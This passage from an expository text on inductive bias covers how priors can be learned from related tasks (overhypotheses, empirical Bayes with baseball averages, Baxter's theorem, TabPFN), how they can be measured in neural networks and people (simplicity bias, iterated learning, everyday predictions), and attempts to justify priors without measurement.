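The example is Goodman's, and he called the belief that every bag has a single colour an *overhypothesis*, because it determines which hypotheses about the new bag are worth considering. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner can acquire one from data. Their model has two levels. At the lower level, each bag has its own share of black marbles. At the upper level, these shares follow a distribution with two parameters: $\beta$, the average share of black marbles across the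 stack, and $\alpha$, which is small if the bags tend to be of one colour and large if they are all mixed in similar proportions. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

The prior thus has the same effect as having already drawn $\alpha$ marbles from the same bag, a fraction $\beta$ of them black. Laplace's rule is the case $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1/2$. In the table, $\beta$ stays at 1/2 and $\alpha$ varies.

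| $\alpha$ | Probability that the second marble matches the first | Probability that 20 marbles from one bag all match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |

The middle column gives the prediction for the new bag, and the right-hand column can be tested against the earlier bags. If someone has drawn 20 marbles from each of 20 bags and found only one colour in each bag, that result is about $10^{20}$ times as probable under $\alpha = 0.02$ as under $\alpha = 2$.

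Kemp and colleagues begin with a broad distribution over $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and update it on the earlier bags. After ten all-black and ten all-white bags, drawing one black marble from a new bag raises the expected share of black marbles in that bag to 0.99. When they instead fix $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 1/2, the expected share is 0.75 whatever the earlier bags contained, because fixing both parameters makes the bags independent of each other. The fixed version is again a factorial prior, with bags in place of individual cases.

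The same method can also show that a link is weak. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, people imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. The model generalises in the same way after being given data on 20 tribes, each with a uniform skin colour and an obesity rate between 10 and 40 per cent.

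To learn about $\alpha$, we need at least two marbles from the same bag, since one marble cannot show whether a bag is mixed. Kemp and colleagues calculated that if someone may draw only 64 marbles, the best way to learn that bags are uniform is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags leaves the distribution over $\alpha$ unchanged.

Children seem to learn overhypotheses from similarly small samples. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up categories, using two objects per category that had the same shape but differed in colour, texture and size. After eight weeks, they showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three candidates. The children chose the object with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a second experiment. Children of 19 months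 do not normally favour shape in this test. The model reproduces the trained children's preference. It also predicts that children will learn equally well without hearing names, provided they understand which objects belong together. However, children trained without names did not extend the rule to new categories.

Some of the prior still comes from the person who builds the model. If every bag seen so far was all black or all white, the overhypotheses "every bag has one colour" and "every bag is either black or white" fit equally well. If the first marble from a new bag is green, the former implies that the whole bag is green, and the latter gives no prediction. Kemp and colleagues also had to fix the distribution over $\alpha$ in advance, although they found that its exact form made little difference to the predictions. They suggest adding further levels until the knowledge at the top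 is so simple or general that it could plausibly be innate. That would explain where a child's prior comes from, but an innate prior can still be wrong.

### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians often take a shortcut called *empirical Bayes*, in which they estimate the parameters of the prior from all the tasks together and then treat them as known. The standard example comes from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). The paper predicts the batting averages (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had batted 45 times.

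Luck strongly affects a player's average over 45 at-bats, so the obvious prediction, that he will keep hitting at that average, is unreliable. If all eighteen players were equally good, chance alone would give their averages a standard deviation of about 0.066. The actual standard deviation was 0.070, so most of the differences between their averages were probably due to luck.

To use this, Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages so that luck has a variance of about 1 for every player. Let $X_i$ be player $i$'s rescaled average and $\theta_i$ his true ability on the same scale. The calculation then has three steps:

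1. Assume that the abilities follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If we knew both numbers, the best estimate of $\theta_i$ would be $\mu + \left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\tau^2}\right)(X_i - \mu)$. When the players hardly differ in ability, $\tau^2$ is small and the estimate stays close to $\mu$.
2. We can't observe the abilities, but the $X_i$ vary through both ability and luck, so their variance is $1 + \tau^2$. Their observed spread therefore provides an estimate of $\tau^2$.
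3. With $k$ players, replace $\mu$ by the group average $\bar X$, and $1/(1+\tau^2)$ by $(k-3)/V$, where $V = \sum_i (X_i - \bar X)^2$. This gives

$$\hat\theta_i = \bar X + \left(1 - \frac{k-3}{V}\right)(X_i - \bar X).$$

For these players $(k-3)/V$ was 0.791, so the formula keeps 21 per cent of each player's deviation from the group average. The table shows six of the 18 players, with values converted back to batting averages.

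| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the rescaled measure, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. Shrinking improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The statisticians used only the same 810 at-bats to measure how much baseball players differ in ability, which Lemm's fourth step seems to rule out.

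The method doesn't even require the abilities to follow a normal distribution. Charles Stein and Willard James had shown that estimates of this kind have a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages whatever the true abilities are, as long as luck is normally distributed and there are enough players (four or more for the formula above). The size of the improvement does depend on the players being alike. For 18 players the expected total error is at most

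$$18 - \frac{225}{15 + D},$$

where $D$ is the sum of the squared differences between the true abilities and their average. The raw averages have an expected error of 18. If all the players are equally good, $D = 0$ and the expected error falls to 3. For $D = 285$ the formula guarantees only that it falls to 17.25.

This guarantee covers the total error over all the players, and the estimate for an individual can get worse. Efron and Morris calculated that shrinkage could make the expected squared error for one unusual player 4.6 times that of his raw average. Roberto Clemente was such a player. His earlier seasons had shown that he was exceptionally good, but the formula treated him as another draw from the same group and predicted .290. Efron and Morris also tried a compromise that moves no estimate more than 0.68 standard deviations from the raw average. It gives .351 for Clemente, close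 to the .346 he achieved, but the total error for the group is higher than with full shrinkage.

The method shrinks estimates less for tasks with more data. Efron and Morris applied a version of it to infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. One city's rate was 29 per cent above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the method reduced the excess to 3.5 per cent. Another city's excess was 21 per cent, with a standard error of only 4 points, and the method reduced it to 19 per cent.

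### Baxter's theorem

The baseball prior had only two unknown numbers. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, asked what it takes to learn an entire hypothesis class from other tasks. In his model, the learner receives $n$ tasks with $m$ training cases each and searches a family of hypothesis classes for one that contains a good predictor for every task. It then uses that class for new tasks. In character recognition, for example, one task is to tell "A" from all other characters, and another is to do the same for "B". A hypothesis class here consists of all the predictors that use a particular set of visual features.

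For a fixed accuracy and level of confidence, the number of training cases needed per task is at most proportional to

$$a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

Here $a$ is the number of cases a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and $b$ measures how rich the set of possible features is. If a neural network with $W$ adjustable weights computes $k$ features from the input, and each task combines those features in its own way, then $a$ is about $k$ and $b$ is about $W$. If $k = 10$ and $W = 10{,}000$, then, ignoring constants, a single task needs about 10,010 cases, whereas 100 tasks learned together need about 110 each. The total for $n$ tasks is $na + b$, so the $b$ cases needed to find the features are counted only once.

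To apply the features to new tasks, the learner must also train on enough tasks, and the number needed grows in proportion to $W$. Once it has learned suitable features, it needs only about $k$ cases for a new task. The theorem is more useful for showing how these requirements grow than for calculating their size. With its explicit constants, a margin of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence requires more than 100,000 tasks, however small the family.

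Baxter pointed out in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (1996) that an upper limit that falls as $n$ grows does not prove that sharing saves anything. He later proved a lower limit of the same form for yes-or-no features, so the saving is real in that case. In the Bayesian version, a learner that already knows the true prior gains nothing from more tasks, which makes sense if the earlier tasks are useful only as evidence about the prior.

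All this assumes that the tasks, including future ones, are independent draws from a single distribution. As with random sampling of cases, the guarantee applies to an average, in this case over tasks. If the chosen class allows an average error of 2 per cent across tasks, at most one task in ten can have an error of 20 per cent or more, but the theorem doesn't identify which tasks those are.

The family of classes is itself an assumption, which Baxter calls the *hyper-bias*. If no class in the family suits the tasks, more tasks will not help. If the family contains only the class of all functions, the learner has nothing to choose between and is in the same position as Mitchell's learner without a bias. Baxter argues that a good hyper-bias is often much easier to find than a good bias. For example, it is easier to believe that some small set of features will work for all characters than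 to name the features. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, he trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters, then successfully used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

### Gaussian process priors from past experiments

Surveys of many lakes at the same positions can be enough to estimate a Gaussian process prior, but a complete survey of one lake is not. We could estimate the mean at each position by averaging the measurements there over the lakes, and the covariance between two positions by averaging the product of their measurements' deviations from those means.

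*Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization* (Wang, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) does this for choosing the settings used to train a neural network, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The unknown function takes the settings and returns the trained network's error rate, so each measurement means training a network. *Bayesian optimisation* uses a Gaussian process to decide which settings to try next. Even experts find it hard to say what prior such a function should have, so Wang and colleagues fitted one to past tasks, each a combination of a type of network and a data set.

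They fitted the prior in two ways. In the first, they computed means and covariances across tasks, as with the lakes, and found the Gaussian process that matched them most closely. When there are fewer tasks than inputs, the estimated covariances describe only some of the directions in which the functions can vary, so the rest must come from restricting the form of the process. In the second, they chose the process that maximised the product of the marginal likelihoods of all the tasks. The rower could choose $\rho$ in the same way, except that here the evidence comes from many functions.

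To gather data on past tasks, Wang and colleagues trained networks with tens of thousands of combinations of settings on images, text and protein sequences, which took about 12,000 machine-days. Using the prior learned from these data, their method was on average at least three times as efficient at finding good settings as the best competing method, both on tasks of this kind and on an older set of benchmarks.

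The theoretical guarantees assume that the past functions and the new one are drawn independently from the same unknown Gaussian process. Users no longer have to specify a prior, but they do have to decide which past tasks are relevant. That is probably easier for an engineer than choosing a covariance, though it still requires judging how the new function resembles the old ones.

### Priors written as a program

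People can also train a network to predict under a prior they have written down. Such a *prior-fitted network* learns from artificial tasks generated by a program that its designers choose. In the marble example, suppose a program picks a share of black marbles uniformly at random, draws two marbles from a bag with that share, and repeats this millions of times. Among the simulated bags whose first marble is black, the second is black in two thirds. A network that is given the first marble and learns accurate probabilities for the second will therefore predict 2/3 after a black marble, as Laplace's rule does, although nobody gave it the formula. If the program produced mostly single-coloured bags, the network would learn to predict a probability close to 1.

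TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applies this idea to tables, such as a table with one row per patient and one column per test result. Its training data come from the following procedure:

1. Choose at random the size of the table, the number of columns and the difficulty of the task.
2. Generate a random network of causes and effects. Each effect depends on its causes through a randomly chosen rule, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, plus noise.
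3. Feed random numbers in at the start of this causal network, once for each row. Pick some points of the network as the columns of the table and one as the quantity to predict.
4. Hide that quantity in some of the rows, and train TabPFN to predict it from the complete rows and the visible columns.

TabPFN trained on about 100 million program-generated tables over two weeks, using eight graphics cards. Given a real table, it uses the complete rows to fill in the missing values in one pass, without further training. Its answers approximate the Bayesian predictions under the prior that the generating program defines. That prior expresses the designers' beliefs about how real tables arise, for instance that columns share causes and that some columns are irrelevant.

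Hollmann and colleagues then tested the result on real data sets, 29 for predicting a category and 28 for predicting a number, all with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For each data set, they trained on 90 per cent of the rows, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each data set got 1 and the worst got 0. The strongest competitor was CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

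| Task | Settings | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category | default | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Predicting a category | tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting a number | default | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting a number | tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

TabPFN also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the training rows. A better prior should have this effect, since it supplies information that CatBoost has to get from data. But TabPFN's developers made these comparisons themselves, and *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports no such advantage on medical data. Hollmann and colleagues expect other methods to do better on larger tables and on functions that are far from smooth.

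TabPFN's success on a benchmark shows that predictions based on its prior are accurate on tables like those in the benchmark, which is enough for most users. It does not show that the prior is true, and real tables do not come from random causal networks with the particular rules the prior assumes.

### Checking an assumption about tasks

Data from other tasks can support a prior in a way that Lemm's count rules out within a single task. Suppose a surveyor picks 299 lakes at random from all the lakes in a large region and takes soundings at all 201 positions in each. The depth never changes by more than half a metre per metre in any of them. The same calculation as for the range of depths gives her 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the region's lakes break this bound. If she then picks another lake at random, she can rely on the bound at every position there before taking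 any soundings. The 299 surveys took 60,099 soundings, which is hard to justify for one more lake but reasonable for thousands.

She has replaced an assumption about how positions in a lake are linked with one about how lakes are linked. The new assumption is easier to test, because she can form a prior from some lakes and see how well it predicts the others. This is the held-out test with tasks in place of cases, so the number of tasks determines its precision. If 29 data sets were drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 23 percentage points for the share of tasks on which one method beats another, however many rows each data set contained. Benchmark collections are also not random samples, because people select data sets that are interesting, varied and available.

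The test is no help with a task unlike the earlier ones. If the next body of water is a flooded quarry, the 299 lakes provide no evidence about its walls. Hollmann and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained TabPFN further on some sine curves and tested it on others. The extra training helped more when the new curves resembled the ones used in training.

A new task's training cases may reveal that it differs from the earlier tasks. A white marble after a black one shows that this bag is mixed, and two soundings on either side of a quarry wall would break the surveyor's bound. But if her few soundings all fall on the quarry's flat floor, they will look like soundings from an ordinary lake. To rule out a wall between them, she would have to sound the remaining positions, as Lemm said.

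We could also try to measure the link between kinds of task. *HyperBO+* (2022), a follow-up to the work on past tuning experiments, goes one level higher and learns a distribution over Gaussian process priors. It still assumes that the mean is the same everywhere and that the correlation between two inputs depends only on their relative position. Each higher level also has less data. The baseball study had 810 at-bats but only 18 players from which to estimate how much ability varies, and it covered only one season, so it could not estimate how that variation changes between seasons.

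## Measuring the priors that people and neural networks already have

People and neural networks often predict untested cases well, so they must have useful inductive biases. Lemm's count concerns how hard it is to verify that a prior is true. Finding out which prior a learner has is a separate and often much easier task, because we can query the learner as often as we like. To learn how a program fills in a lake bed between soundings, we can run it on thousands of sets of made-up soundings. This will show that the program draws straight lines between soundings, but not whether real lake beds have that shape.

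### Neural networks with random weights

The designers of a prior-fitted network know roughly which prior it has, because they wrote the program that generates its training data. Nobody writes down a prior for an ordinary neural network. The network computes its output from its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, which programmers set at random and training then changes until the outputs match the training cases. The network computes some function even before training, so if we draw the weights at random many times and record the function each time, how often each function appears gives us a prior.

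For a very small network we can calculate the frequencies by hand. Let a single unit predict whether an apple is sweet from its colour, with $x = 1$ for red and $x = 0$ for green. It predicts "sweet" if $wx + b > 0$. If we draw $w$ and $b$ independently from a standard normal distribution, the four possible functions have these probabilities:

| | Green apples sweet | Green apples sour |
|---|---|---|
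| Red apples sweet | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Red apples sour | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Suppose we taste a red apple, find it sweet, and keep only the random units that predict this. Three quarters of them predict that green apples are sweet too, so the unit's prior favours generalising from red apples to green ones. We can weaken this prior by drawing $w$ from a distribution eight times as wide and leaving $b$ alone. The share then falls to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent of a factorial prior.

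Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this by experiment for functions of seven yes/no inputs. These inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The procedure was as follows:

1. Take a network with ten layers of 40 units, which is large enough to represent every one of these functions.
2. Draw its weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$.
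3. Feed in all 128 combinations and write the outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones.
4. Compute the string's complexity $K$ with a measure related to file compression, which gives low values to repetitive strings.
5. Repeat this 100 million times and compare how often a function occurs with how complex it is.

With $\sigma_w = 1$, the probability of a function with complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$. The number of such functions grows roughly as $2^K$, so the two trends cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. The two rates must match closely for this to hold. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$ instead, the total probability of functions with complexity $K$ would grow about a thousandfold each time $K$ rose by 100, and the network would produce mostly complex functions.

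Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had reported the same preference for simple functions in 2018. But their networks' bias hardly changes with the distribution of the weights, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalise well. Mingard and colleagues used a type of unit for which a larger $\sigma_w$ weakens the bias. With $\sigma_w = 8$, they estimate that the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this is too little to offset the number of complex functions.

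They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 combinations until no training errors remained, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, the networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made significantly more errors on the unseen combinations than those with $\sigma_w = 1$. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit did no better than chance, as Mitchell's argument implies.

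Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where training starts, so the training procedure might have caused the difference. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits $m$ random training cases with probability about $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. For $m = 64$, this is 4 per cent if $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and less than one in $10^{19}$ if $\varepsilon = 0.5$. They multiplied such probabilities by the prior probability of each level of complexity to forecast how complex the learned functions would be. The forecast matched the trained networks well for both values of $\sigma_w$, which is good evidence that the prior was responsible, at least in networks of this size. Mingard and colleagues expect training to add important biases of its own in large models such as GPT-4.

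A prior can also serve the same purpose as a restricted hypothesis class. In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. The learner that picks at random did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, which a user would not normally know. As they raised the limit, this learner's error grew steadily, while the error of the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ hardly changed. Such a network seldom picks a needlessly complex function, although bounds based on the VC dimension are not informative about it.

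Even 100 million draws measure very little of this prior directly. A function that is $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average still has a probability of only about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, so it would almost certainly not appear among them. Mingard and colleagues can estimate such probabilities only by grouping functions by complexity and extrapolating the trend. Lemm's count applies to priors over functions too, because nobody can measure the probabilities of $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ functions one at a time. Describing the whole prior requires an assumption that links functions of similar complexity.

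They found a similar pattern with two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). Raising $\sigma_w$ made random networks produce more complex functions and trained networks worse at classifying new images. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions. These systems were too large for the full calculation.

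Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across many sciences shows that the networks' biases reflect something deep about nature. This success is evidence that the biases suit the problems on which people have tested networks, but it is weaker evidence about nature in general, because researchers are more likely to publish networks' successes than their failures.

### Equal scores and different rules

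A held-out test shows whether a learner's prior suits cases from the test distribution. Two learners can get the same score and still make different predictions on other cases.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its pneumonia patients with a portable scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and everyone else with a fixed scanner, which does not. One program diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and another from the mark. If both are always right on this hospital's patients, they will score the same on any number of held-out X-rays from the hospital. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, the program that relies on the mark will diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

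The rule about the mark is also much simpler than any rule about lungs, so a bias towards simple functions favours it. For this reason, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved. A simple system that seems to solve such a problem, even on held-out data, has most likely found a shortcut that will fail under somewhat different conditions. The paper's remedy uses a network with very limited capacity to detect shortcuts. If even that network does well, the data probably contain one.

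This advice conflicts with a general preference for simplicity, and which is better depends on the problem. When the target was a simple function of seven inputs, distrusting simple solutions would have made the networks worse. Someone who follows the advice needs to know beforehand that the problem is hard, which is again prior knowledge.

We can find out which rule a program uses comparatively easily, by pasting the mark onto X-rays of healthy lungs and checking whether the diagnosis changes. But we still need data from patients at another hospital to find out whether the rule will work there.

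### How much prior information a task needs

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, proposed a way to measure how much a learner must know in advance to do well on a task. Of all the hypotheses that fit the training cases, take the fraction whose error on new cases is at most $\varepsilon$. The task's *inductive bias complexity* is

$$I = -\log_2(\text{fraction of data-fitting hypotheses that also generalise}).$$

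After two tastings at the apple market, 64 of the 256 functions fit the results. Only one of them is right about all six remaining kinds, so the shopper needs $\log_2 64 = 6$ more bits of information to identify it. Restricting the shopper to functions that depend on at most one feature supplies all six bits, if the true function is one of them. In the experiment with 128 combinations, predicting the 64 unseen ones perfectly takes 64 bits if we start from all functions. Allowing up to six errors lowers this to about 38 bits.

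Nobody can list the functions that classify photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues approximated the fraction. Their hypothesis space contains every function that does not vary on a scale finer than some distance $\delta$, which they set to the gap between classes. They treat the images of each class as points on an $m$-dimensional sphere of radius $r$, where $m$ is the number of independent ways in which the images vary. The number of adjustable coefficients in a function from this space grows like $(r/\delta)^m$, and each training image fixes only one coefficient per class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the data fix 500,000 coefficients and the prior has to determine the rest.

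The prior information needed therefore grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, much as the number of grid points did under a smoothness bound, but falls only about linearly with the number of training cases. The estimate for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is about $10^{41}$ bits. For Omniglot, where the learner must distinguish handwritten characters after seeing one example of each, it is about $10^{145}$ bits. Omniglot's estimate is higher, even though its characters look simpler than photographs, because the input to the learner is a whole set of example images, which can vary in far more ways than a single image.

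These figures far exceed the size of any computer program. They can be this large because a short statement can exclude an enormous number of functions. For ten yes/no features, the statement "at most one feature matters" leaves 22 of the $2^{1024}$ possible functions, so it supplies more than 1,019 bits. But the figures mostly reflect the size of the space the calculation starts from. On ImageNet, the method assigns $2.06 \times 10^{41}$ bits to a simple linear classifier and $2.46 \times 10^{41}$ to the best network in the comparison, although their accuracies differ greatly. Boopathy and colleagues say that they did not design the measure to be quantitatively precise, and their calculation approximates an upper bound.

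In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) start from an explicit probability distribution over hypotheses, draw hypotheses that fit the training data, and record the test error of each. They use two distributions, a Gaussian process and large neural networks trained from random starts. The table compares the bits needed under each with the earlier upper bounds.

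| Task | Upper bound from 2023 | Starting from a Gaussian process | Starting from neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | $4.4 \times 10^{9}$ | 29 | 1 |
| MNIST | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 2,568 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | $3.4 \times 10^{32}$ | 2,670 | 327 |
| Omniglot | $1.8 \times 10^{145}$ | 2,857 | 1,926 |

The two papers used somewhat different versions of the pole and Omniglot tasks. On MNIST, choosing neural networks over this Gaussian process provides about 2,530 bits. It provides fewer on Omniglot, where an ordinary network has no built-in assumption that a new image relates to its label in the same way as the example images relate to theirs.

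The ranking of the tasks is more believable than the numbers. If a task needs 2,568 bits, only one hypothesis in $2^{2568}$ predicts well enough, and no sample will ever contain one. The 2024 method therefore fits a curve to the errors of the sampled hypotheses, nearly all of which predict much worse, and extrapolates. Its error guarantee assumes that the curve is also accurate at the extreme end, where there are no samples. Estimates of a lake bed's steepest slope had the same weakness.

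Both versions also describe how well a prior suits a task when we can already determine the test error or have chosen a target for it. To learn whether a particular network reaches that target, we still have to measure its error on test cases.

### Chains of learners

We can't randomise the connections in a person's brain, and people often can't say what they assume, so psychologists measure their priors with a method like the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. In 1932 Frederic Bartlett asked people to reproduce something from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person to memorise. According to Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky in *Iterated learning*, he concluded that the reproductions increasingly agreed with the participants' biases.

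Griffiths and Kalish proved a precise version of this in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* and developed it further in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). In *iterated learning*, each learner infers a hypothesis from data and then produces the data for the next learner. If all the learners use Bayes' rule with the same prior and choose each hypothesis with its posterior probability, later learners eventually choose each hypothesis with its prior probability, whichever hypothesis the first learner held.

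For example, suppose every learner knows that a bag of marbles is either 90 per cent black or 10 per cent black, and gives the mostly black kind a prior probability of 0.7. The first learner believes the bag is mostly white, draws a marble from a bag of that kind and shows it to the second. Each later learner updates on the marble it is shown, picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities, and draws a marble from a bag of the chosen kind for the next learner. The probability of picking "mostly black" is 0.28 for the second learner, 0.45 for the third, 0.55 for the fourth and 0.70 for the eleventh.

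To see why it stops at 0.7, suppose some learner picks each hypothesis $h$ with its prior probability $p(h)$. The data $d$ that this learner produces then have exactly the probabilities $p(d)$ that the next learner would expect before seeing them. The next learner therefore picks $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d p(d)\,p(h \mid d) = p(h),$$

which is the prior again. The chain reaches this state from any starting point as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) points out that the process mirrors Gibbs sampling, a standard way for computers to draw from a complicated distribution by redrawing one part of it at a time.

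The method works best when each learner sees very little data. With one marble per learner, the gap between the current probability and the prior halves in fewer than two steps. With ten marbles, each learner nearly always recovers the previous learner's hypothesis, and halving the gap takes about 320 steps.

The result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If everyone in the example picks the more probable hypothesis instead of sampling, they say "mostly black" after a black marble and "mostly white" after a white one. The chain then settles at a probability of 0.5 for "mostly black". With a prior of 0.95, a single white marble doesn't change anyone's answer, and the chain settles at 1. Such a chain misrepresents the prior, and an experimenter who sees only the final answers may not notice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* explains that biases in how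 people reproduce what they learned also shape the outcome, along with biases in learning. If people find one kind of drawing easier to make, a chain of drawings may drift towards it for that reason alone.

Kalish and colleagues tested the prediction by having people learn a function and passing each person's answers on to the next as training data. The chains converged on functions that reflected the learners' inductive biases, as predicted. Other researchers have used such chains to study people's priors about categories, causal relationships, proportions and everyday quantities, according to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024).

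That paper applies the method to language models, asking them about the strength of causes, proportions and everyday quantities. The experimenter puts some data in the prompt, asks for an estimate, generates new data from the estimate and puts those in the next prompt. A single model can take every place in the chain because it retains nothing from earlier prompts unless the experimenter includes it. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) had used a related method on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. It argues that generating text this way can uncover odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

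How a learner chooses its answers matters in practice for language models, because a user can set a model to give its most probable answer every time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* examines this problem for estimates of proportions and proposes a way to tell whether a model's answers are random or deterministic. Without such a check, we can't safely treat the answers at the end of a chain as the model's prior.

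### Predictions of everyday durations

A chain can show how much people expect films to earn, but not how much films actually earn. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) compared people's expectations with records. Students predicted, for example, the total earnings of a film that had taken 10 million dollars so far. Two groups, of 208 and 142 students, made such predictions about films, poems, lifespans, cakes in the oven and several other subjects. Each student saw one value per subject.

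The correct prediction depends on the prior. Let $t$ be the amount so far and $T$ the total. If we are equally likely to come across something at any point in its course, the probability density of observing $t$ is $1/T$ for every $t$ up to $T$. Multiplying this by the prior for $T$ gives the posterior, and its median is a sensible guess. Different priors lead to different rules:

- Lifespans roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The prediction is about 75 for anyone much younger than that, and slightly above the current age for the very old.
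- Film earnings roughly follow a power law, in which the prior density is proportional to $T^{-\gamma}$. The median is $2^{1/\gamma}\,t$, so the rule is to multiply. For real films the factor is about 1.5, which turns 40 million dollars into 60 million.
- The reigns of Egyptian pharaohs roughly follow a density proportional to $T e^{-T/\beta}$. The median is $t + \beta \ln 2$, so the rule is to add a constant.

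Griffiths and Tenenbaum estimated the real distributions from public records, including 5,302 films, 1,000 poems and 619 cake recipes. For lifespans, film lengths, film earnings, poem lengths and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives, they could not distinguish the students' median answers from the best predictions. The answers for cakes were also close, even though baking times follow an irregular distribution. No single rule could have produced these results, because multiplying by 1.5 would have a 75-year-old living to 112. (The researchers dropped a question about the length of marriages because 52 per cent of the students answered "forever".)

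The students did worse on pharaohs, because the constant they rightly added was too large. Records of 126 reigns give $\beta = 9.34$, so a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years should rule for about 17.5 in total. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students for the length of a typical reign, the median answer was 30 years, which corresponds to $\beta = 17.9$ and a prediction of about 23.4 years. With this value, the formula closely matched the original students' answers. Students have seen many films but have no experience of pharaohs' reigns, so they probably learned the accurate priors from earlier cases, much as the statisticians learned about baseball players.

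There was no agreed distribution of telephone hold times to compare with people's answers, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum worked backwards from the answers. They found that a power law with $\gamma = 2.43$ fitted best, which means multiplying the time so far by about 1.33. They noted that this agrees with some recent models of queues, assuming that people's predictions are nearly optimal. That assumption needs checking, because the same reasoning applied to the students' answers about pharaohs' reigns would have given a typical reign of 30 years, when the records imply about 16.

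Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, objected that the accurate answers were averages over many people. If each student remembers only a few films and guesses from those, individual guesses will be poor, but their errors may largely cancel in the median. Simple models of this kind could explain the results without each person having an accurate prior. The original experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because one answer per student reveals very little about that student's prior. It does show that the group's answers match the records, whether the knowledge lies in each student or is spread among them.

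## Attempts to justify a prior without measuring it

Knowing which prior a person or program has does not show that the prior is true, and verifying it at every input takes too many measurements. Philosophers and mathematicians have therefore looked for arguments that justify a prior without measuring it, or that show the choice of prior does not matter.

### Natural and uninformative priors

Lemm traces the term "a priori" to Kant, who held that people necessarily have certain knowledge without checking it against experience. If people could not think of a false prior, any prior they thought of would be correct. But they can easily think of many incompatible priors for the same lake. In *A priori information and a posteriori control*, Lemm sees no reason to expect them to be lucky enough to pick the right one.

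Lemm concludes that, considered abstractly, no prior is more natural than any other, even if some look more natural, such as a Gaussian process with a constant mean. His objection to priors with one adjustable number applies here too. A surveyor can subtract any reference function from the soundings, not just a constant, and assume that the remainder is smooth.

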